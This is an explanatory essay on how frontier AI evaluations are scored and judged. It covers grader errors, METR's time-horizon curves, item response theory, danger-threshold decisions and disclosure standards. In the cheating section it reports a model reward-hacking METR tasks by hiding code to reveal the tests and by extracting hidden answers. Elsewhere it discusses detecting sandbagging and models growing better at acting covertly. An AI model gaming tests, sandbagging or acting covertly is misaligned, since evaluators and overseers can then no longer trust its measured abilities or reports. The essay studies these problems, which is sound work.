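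For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions from six benchmarks. They examined 308 apparent errors by Sol and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to Sol. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both used rule-based graders, they attributed 88 of 130 apparent errors to the grader.

After corrections, Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Much of this rise could come from how Ansari and colleagues chose the questions to remove. To save time, the physicists checked only the 98 of 202 questions on which all of Sol's attempts in a separate set of runs had been marked wrong. They excluded 86 of these as faulty. Removing 86 failed questions is enough by itself to raise a score from 47.3% to 82.3% (0.473 × 202/116 ≈ 0.823). Any faulty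 questions that Sol had passed stayed in, as did any wrong answers that the grader had accepted. The researchers reply that Sol had often solved an excluded question correctly and failed only because the reference answer was wrong.

The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The physicists checked all 50 questions, whether or not Sol had passed them, repaired 29 and removed one. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader before and after. The repairs involved judgment but did not depend on removing the questions Sol had failed.

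In a test of dangerous knowledge, a grader that rejected correct answers in this way would make a model look safer than it is. But an evaluator who rechecked only the failures might overcorrect.

### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

Even with an accurate grader, it can be unclear how to score a run that the model passed by reward hacking. In one of METR's tasks, Sol revealed the tests it would have to pass by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

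These runs do not show whether Sol could have done the work honestly, so each way of scoring them depends on a guess. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, succeeds honestly on two, fails honestly on three and cheats on five. The table shows how each scoring method affects this example and how it changed Sol's 50% time horizon.

| Treatment of cheating | Score in the example | Assumption | Sol's time horizon (95% interval) |
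|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 2 of 10 | The model could not have done any of these tasks honestly | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 2 of 5 | It would have succeeded on them as often as on similar tasks | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 7 of 10 | It could have done all of them honestly | Over 270 hours |

When METR left out the runs in which Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the interval reaches 11,400 hours. The same issue arose on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4, whose horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR's reviewers excluded reward hacking.

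METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the task can also affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could find a different rate with the same model. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, since this replaces the guess with data. But that takes time, and the model may find another loophole.

### The curve behind a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon to express AI performance in units that people understand. They paid skilled people to do software tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. Where a task gave a range of scores, Kwa and colleagues chose a pass mark based on human performance and turned each attempt into a pass or a failure.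 They then fitted this curve for each agent:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can have quite different 80% horizons, depending on the slope β. With logarithms to base 2, β is the slope per doubling of task length. The chance of success is 80% when the expression inside σ equals ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 0.7, the task has to be 1.39/0.7 ≈ 2 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour. If β is 1.4, the task has to be only about one doubling shorter, and an agent with the same 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of about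 2 hours.

| Task length | Chance of success, slope 0.7 | Chance of success, slope 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |

Both agents have a horizon of 4 hours. A company that wanted reliable help with short tasks would prefer the agent with the steeper slope. But the other agent is more than three times as likely to complete a 16-hour task, so it would be the greater concern if that task were an attack on a network.

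Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more short tasks and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks. The 99% horizon would be about 2.5 minutes on the shallow curve above and 25 minutes on the steep one.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete, though people often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone. An agent does not necessarily have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

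The human times also depend on who does the work. In a small sample of problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's testers usually start with no background knowledge, so a task METR rates at 10 hours might take someone who knows the code 2 hours or less.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least 8 hours. METR (2026) measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the suite, few results show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate of that length depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore considers estimates above 16 hours from this suite unreliable.

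In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software, a penalty for steep slopes that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

METR (2026) then tested other choices, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, whose standard estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes. In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to about 9 hours, even though the change only added successes. The standard curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. Removing them made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

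Leaving out public tasks lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate. The forum post *how to game the metr plot* raises a similar concern about METR's original suite. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between 1 and 4 hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks of that length.

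Task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Some of the longest tasks probably look long partly because of these errors, which would make the horizons of the strongest models too high. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out reductions from zero to 60%.

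The growth rate of horizons is more certain than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves every model's estimate in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people's times typically differ.

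The longer tasks in METR's November update should help with the upper end. The update also includes tasks that require judgment, which are harder to grade. According to Newsroom America, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

### Estimating difficulty from the models' results

METR's curve measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, which may be a poor guide to what is hard for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from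 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can estimate difficulty without human times. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses the simplest version:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of right and wrong answers. Some versions of this method also give each question its own slope, which describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

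This can make testing much cheaper, because a question that every model passes or every model fails reveals little about how they differ. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A single safety score could therefore hide a model's weakness on one factor if it is strong on another.

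Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the method to detect simple forms of sandbagging. If a model fails easy questions but passes hard ones, its pattern of answers is very unlikely under the fitted equation. The method would probably not catch a model that sandbagged by failing the questions a weaker model would fail.

An estimated ability is only as good as the assumptions behind it. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists four:

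- Dimensionality: the questions depend on as many abilities as the equation includes. The simplest version has one, but the study of planning found evidence of two distinct planning abilities.
- Local independence: once ability is taken into account, success on one question does not make success on another more likely. Questions about the same passage, or several marks for the same answer, can break this rule.
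- Item fit: success on each question really does rise with ability in the way the equation describes.
- Invariance: each question has the same difficulty for every group of models. If one developer's training data included some of the questions, its models would find them easier and their estimated ability would be too high.

The method also can't show whether a factor represents the quality it is named after. An estimate of "safety" from refusal benchmarks has the same weaknesses as the refusal rates used to calculate it.

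### Reporting every defensible analysis

When several analyses are reasonable, an evaluator can run them all and publish all the results, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026), in *Position*, argue for something similar in sciences that observe their subject indirectly. Their main example is research on brain recordings, where scientists process the signals in many defensible ways but often report a conclusion as if there were only one way to process them. A multiverse analysis takes little extra work in AI evaluation because all the analyses can use the same runs.

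METR's post on Opus 4.6 contains enough results for a small multiverse analysis. The table combines three choices: whether to include public tasks, whether each model has its own slope or all models share one, and whether to correct for errors in the task lengths. The figures marked "about" are calculated from METR's percentages.

| Tasks | Slope | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected for errors in task length |
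|---|---|---|---|
| All | Separate | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| All | Shared | About 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Private only | Separate | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Private only | Shared | About 5 h 45 min | 5 h 36 min |

METR's standard analysis gives the highest of the eight figures, more than twice the lowest. METR notes that reasonable choices generally give figures within its published confidence interval, which is very wide. When METR left out each family of related tasks in turn and predicted its results from the rest, a shared slope gave the most accurate predictions. That evidence gives at least as much reason to believe the estimate of about 8 hours as the 12-hour estimate.

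This table leaves out choices that would raise the estimate. METR calculates task lengths only from successful human attempts, although people who failed might have needed much longer to finish. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A similar increase would put the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 at 15 to 18 hours.

The range in such a table is not a confidence interval, because the analyses are not equally plausible and an evaluator can widen or narrow the range by choosing which ones to include. It is best, then, to list the analyses before seeing the results. All eight figures also rely on the same suite, so they provide little information about how a different set of tasks would change the estimate, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty.

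For GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator would need to repeat the whole table for each way of treating cheating. The three treatments gave horizons that differed by a factor of more than 20, while the eight figures for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of just over two. A better curve would therefore do little to settle Sol's horizon until someone finds out which tasks it can complete without cheating.

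## How people judge a result against a danger threshold

OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement even though METR could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon. Most decisions about danger thresholds are similarly difficult because people have to make them before every doubt is resolved.

### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence alone cannot settle whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers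 now call this the argument from inductive risk.

A short calculation shows how the costs enter. Suppose that a false alarm costs F, for example because the developer delays a release for no good reason, and that a missed danger costs M. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, treating it as dangerous costs less on average when:

pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F/(F + M)

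| Cost of a missed danger compared with a false alarm | Treat the model as dangerous if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as high | 20% |
| 19 times as high | 5% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |

Two people can agree there is a 10% chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and still disagree about releasing it, if they weigh false alarms and missed dangers differently. The developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. A developer that considered only its own losses would demand too much evidence before calling a model dangerous.

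Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. For AI, this would mean that evaluators estimate p and a government weighs the consequences. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has still decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

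Heather Douglas extended his argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In studies of the pollutant dioxin, pathologists disagreed about which growths in rats' livers were cancerous. Counting the doubtful growths as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. METR faces a similar choice when it decides whether to count a cheating run as a failure.

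### Expert-level biology scores below the threshold

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did well on the first, which OpenAI considered close to saturation, or becoming too easy to separate strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still judged o3 below High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to do so.

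Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that OpenAI had not explained how it reached this verdict or what results would have changed it. He thought the scores seemed to suggest a dangerous ability and certainly did not rule one out. He made similar complaints about other developers. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores, so readers could not tell whether the model was weaker than an expert. Anthropic had warned in an earlier system card that one of its biology tests could no longer rule out danger because models had become too capable for it, but it did not repeat the warning when it reported the same test for its next models.

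If OpenAI had argued that good answers to written questions don't show that a model would help a novice in a laboratory, only low scores would have been informative, and it would have needed other evidence that o3 was safe. Its phrase "on the cusp" also leaves unstated how it weighed a missed danger against a false alarm. If the phrase meant even a 20% chance that o3 had already reached High, treating o3 as below the threshold made sense only if a missed danger was less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

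OpenAI and Anthropic soon began to act on weaker evidence of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 after testers found that it might be able to help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested this "might be possible". In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

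Both companies also describe their reasoning more fully than before. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI compiles its results, along with observations that affect how to interpret them, into a report for an internal advisory group. The group's decision also reflects a "holistic judgement" of all the evidence. Anthropic's policy now requires periodic risk reports that cover the threats, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify exactly which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Stein-Perlman's question about what would change a developer's mind therefore remains largely unanswered.

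### Anthropic's second weapons threshold

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. It treats its recent models as having reached the first but not the second.

The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, drew on an exercise in which experts had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. One task concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare-earth elements. Both were presumably safe substitutes for weapons research. The main results, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the system card, were mixed.

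| Suggests a dangerous ability | Suggests that the ability is still limited |
|---|---|
| 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model | No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | The model overestimated how original small variations on existing work were, and cited papers of little relevance |

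Anthropic decided that these results did not amount to CB-2. This is reasonable, because a plan that wouldn't work poses little threat, even if the model saved the people writing it three weeks. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have met the threshold. He also doubted that the exercise would catch the first model to cross it. Each new model is only a modest improvement on one that Anthropic has already judged acceptable, so models could gradually pass CB-2 without any one of them seeming alarming.

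Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. The new versions may well be better, but a reader who finds "not reached" in two successive reports should check that both refer to the same threshold.

### Agreeing with a verdict but not with the argument

The 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. According to a blogger's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its risk estimate for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because models had saturated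 its best tests.

Anthropic supported the misalignment rating with eight claims rather than a score. These include that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

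Agreement of this kind supports the verdict more than the argument, which Anthropic reuses. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2, it reviewed the eight claims and recorded what had changed. The new model was better at acting covertly, which weakened several claims, but Anthropic concluded that the rating still held because it had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz likes this way of reporting but worries that Anthropic could dismiss one small change after another and keep an argument that is no longer credible.

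A rating in words is also hard to act on. "Low" could mean a 1% chance of catastrophe or a 0.01% chance. If a missed danger were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, someone using the formula would treat the model as dangerous at 1% but not at 0.01%.

### Has Anthropic doubled its pace of progress?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more exact than most. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a model could meet it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this. The other way to meet the threshold is a doubling in the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. This route has several conditions:

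- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.
- Anthropic must either observe the doubling or expect it.

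Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, other parts of the work could slow progress. If AI made half of a project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8).

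Two other measures have the same limitation. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and concise as before. Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. The share shows who is doing the work, but not how fast models are improving.

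In the August report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report, in both an original and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

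METR responded to the August report in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's researchers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Using figures from Anthropic's private version of the report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. This is less than 2, but the data are far too uncertain to distinguish the two numbers, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

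METR published a second study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and around 15 interviews with staff. One of its main measures was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then.

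| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Pace relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Indicators for models up to mid-July | Below 2 |
| METR, review of that report | The same period, using the private figures | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Growth of the index, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR, October assessment | Growth of the index, including those models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
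| METR, October assessment | Overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 system card | Growth of the index | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

The figure of 3 is the upper end of METR's overall judgement, not of the interval for the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, the condition that automation must account for a substantial part of the acceleration is easily met, and the main question is whether the pace has doubled.

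### Reading the same trend differently

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the index may show a single jump rather than a steady acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports Ord's argument that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the latest year, the ratio of the new rate to the old is 1.9. If 5 of the 19 points came from the larger run, the underlying rate is 14 points a year and the ratio is 1.4, the figure Ord gets from the real data.

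Ord's reading has become harder to defend since Anthropic added newer models to the index. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic wrote that a change of slope now fits the trend better than the one-time jump it had previously reported. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR did not rely mainly on the index, and that the index was just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may be right, but readers would then have to accept the conclusion based on evidence they can't see.

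The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, but the threshold requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI made a significant contribution. In the invented example, a baseline of 12 points a year instead of 10 would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less well tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals'.

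All these figures come from tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on less well-defined work could be slower. METR warns that the index may therefore overstate the real improvement. The index could also understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

### How Anthropic changed its verdict

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Its estimate was 1.88, below the 2 that would mean a doubling. Mowshowitz points out that when Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. He argues that a company with those results cannot rule out a doubling and should treat the threshold as met.

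Rudner's argument helps explain this disagreement. If we take the 32 refits as a 32% chance that the pace had doubled, treating the threshold as unmet is the better choice only if a missed crossing is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm (0.68/0.32 ≈ 2.1). The 32% is rough, since the refits cover only the statistical uncertainty in the index and the threshold has other conditions. If Anthropic considered a missed crossing ten times as bad as a false alarm, it would need a much lower probability to justify its verdict.

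A day after the date on the system card, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on its current ones. Zinner notes that both documents can be right, because the system card covers a single model and the amendment covers the direction of the company's research. There is also a good reason to count expectations, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, and Anthropic admits that it has in the past recognized an acceleration only afterwards.

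The dispute over whether Anthropic has met its threshold is therefore partly settled, but the decision is hard to check. Zinner observes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives his full statement, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. When Zinner looked on 12 November, Anthropic's newsroom and policy page had no separate announcement of the decision.

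The consequences of meeting a threshold are also unclear. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, but it says only that it is "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Its policy was stricter before February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Because meeting a threshold no longer requires Anthropic to stop, a false alarm now does Anthropic less harm, so by Rudner's reasoning it should be willing to declare a threshold met on weaker evidence.

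### Thresholds fixed in advance or expert judgement

The best argument for fixing a threshold in advance is that people judge evidence differently once they know how the answer will affect them. A team that is about to release a model can usually find a reason to dismiss a worrying score. In 2024, OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion before testing GPT-4o. The model's voice stayed in the low-risk range, but its text marginally crossed into medium risk, and OpenAI published a rating of medium. Samadi thinks this label implies more certainty than the mixed results justified. But because the thresholds were set first, readers can be fairly confident that OpenAI didn't choose the cut-off to suit the score.

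The reliability of a fixed threshold depends on the test it refers to. If OpenAI had committed to classifying any model that matched experts on its biology tests as High, o3 would have been classified as High, and nobody has shown whether that would have been wrong. A company can also abandon its commitments. In 2023, Anthropic promised that before training a model at the current danger level, it would define the next level and the tests to warn of it. Obsolete reported that by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had published general thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning tests. Holden Karnofsky, who supported the 2026 changes to Anthropic's policy, maintains that such specific commitments were a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them makes future cooperation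 harder.

Expert judgement is most useful when the evidence takes a form that nobody planned for. A biologist reading a team's report can see that its method would fail, even if the model that helped write the report gets excellent marks on written tests. METR's researchers changed their view several times about what might slow Anthropic's progress, as they received more detailed information. A rule Anthropic had written before the study could not have taken that information into account.

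Experts can also disagree about what a threshold means. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report on October alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. If the experts work for the developer, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a judgement is sound or just convenient for the developer.

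A developer could combine a fixed trigger with expert judgment by using the trigger to decide who has to make the case. For example, Anthropic could announce that it would treat CB-2 as reached if any team's report scored at least 5 out of 10 for feasibility, unless outside biologists published their reasons for disagreeing. Experts could still declare the threshold reached at a lower score if they saw something alarming. For research acceleration, the trigger could be an estimated 10% chance that the pace has doubled, which would imply that missing a crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm. People who thought it was fifty times as bad could argue for a trigger of 2% before anyone knew the result.

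## What evaluation reports leave out, and whether disclosure would repair it

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to the danger threshold or how unsure Anthropic was.

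### What developers usually withhold

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, compare five kinds of safety claim with the materials a reader would need to check them. (NeurIPS is one of the main conferences for AI research.)

| Claim | Example | What a reader needs | What developers usually withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
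| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, model version, grading procedure, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reasons for the pass mark |
| Effect of safety training | Training cut toxic replies by 80% | Training settings, the model before training, the reward model that scored its replies, test code | Reward model and test code |
| Red-teaming | Outside experts found no help with weapons above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, range of tests | Protocol and reasons for the threshold |
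| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the principles used in training, grading rules, model version | Jailbreaks and grading rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | Most of the method, and any access for outsiders |

The last column gives their judgment of what is typical, not a count of reports. They argue that the more important a claim is, the harder it is to check. Anyone can rerun an ordinary image-recognition test with the published code and test set, but a developer may support a conclusion about overall risk with only a few paragraphs of prose.

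Developers also change public benchmarks without fully explaining how, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). For o3, OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Such a change can improve a test, but readers need to know about it to compare the new score with older ones. Some developers also report only results from models with safeguards switched on. A low score may then reflect refusals, and an attacker with a jailbreak could get much more help than the score suggests.

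The August update to the GPT-5.6 System Card helpfully discloses the reasoning settings used in testing. OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests, such as those on mental health, at the lowest setting, because that covers the vast majority of use, and runs capability tests at the highest. The safety scores may therefore not apply to someone who chooses longer reasoning. OpenAI says the highest setting gives an upper bound on capabilities, which is too strong, because a better harness or a larger token budget could still raise the score. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI had called its capability results a lower bound. OpenAI also concludes that neither model in the update reaches High in AI self-improvement. To check that conclusion, a reader would need to know which results would have led to the opposite one.

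The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data. Readers therefore couldn't rule out contamination in any of those companies' results. The index covers much more than safety tests, so the average is only a rough guide to the quality of evaluation reports.

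### What the reporting standards cover

STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to develop it. Developers can use it as a template for their reports, and outsiders can use it to grade published ones. Its checklist has 28 questions, although some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for AI graders.

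Other schemes have different users. Several outside evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard covering evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest. The NeurIPS proposal would apply to researchers who submit papers. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks and the series by the network of government evaluators are also meant to make practice more consistent.

| Scheme | Who would use it | What they would report |
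|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers and evaluators of chemical and biological risks | The threat, test, grading, elicitation, results, human comparison and interpretation |
| AEF-1 | Outside evaluators | Working conditions and conflicts of interest |
| NeurIPS proposal | Researchers who make safety claims about frontier models | Each claim, its scope, the materials needed to check it, and who may see them |

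STREAM covers some of the details that can change a result better than others. The table compares its summary checklist with seven of them.

| Detail | Coverage in STREAM's checklist |
|---|---|
| Harness | A sufficiently detailed description of elicitation |
| Budget | No separate question, though a full description of elicitation should include it |
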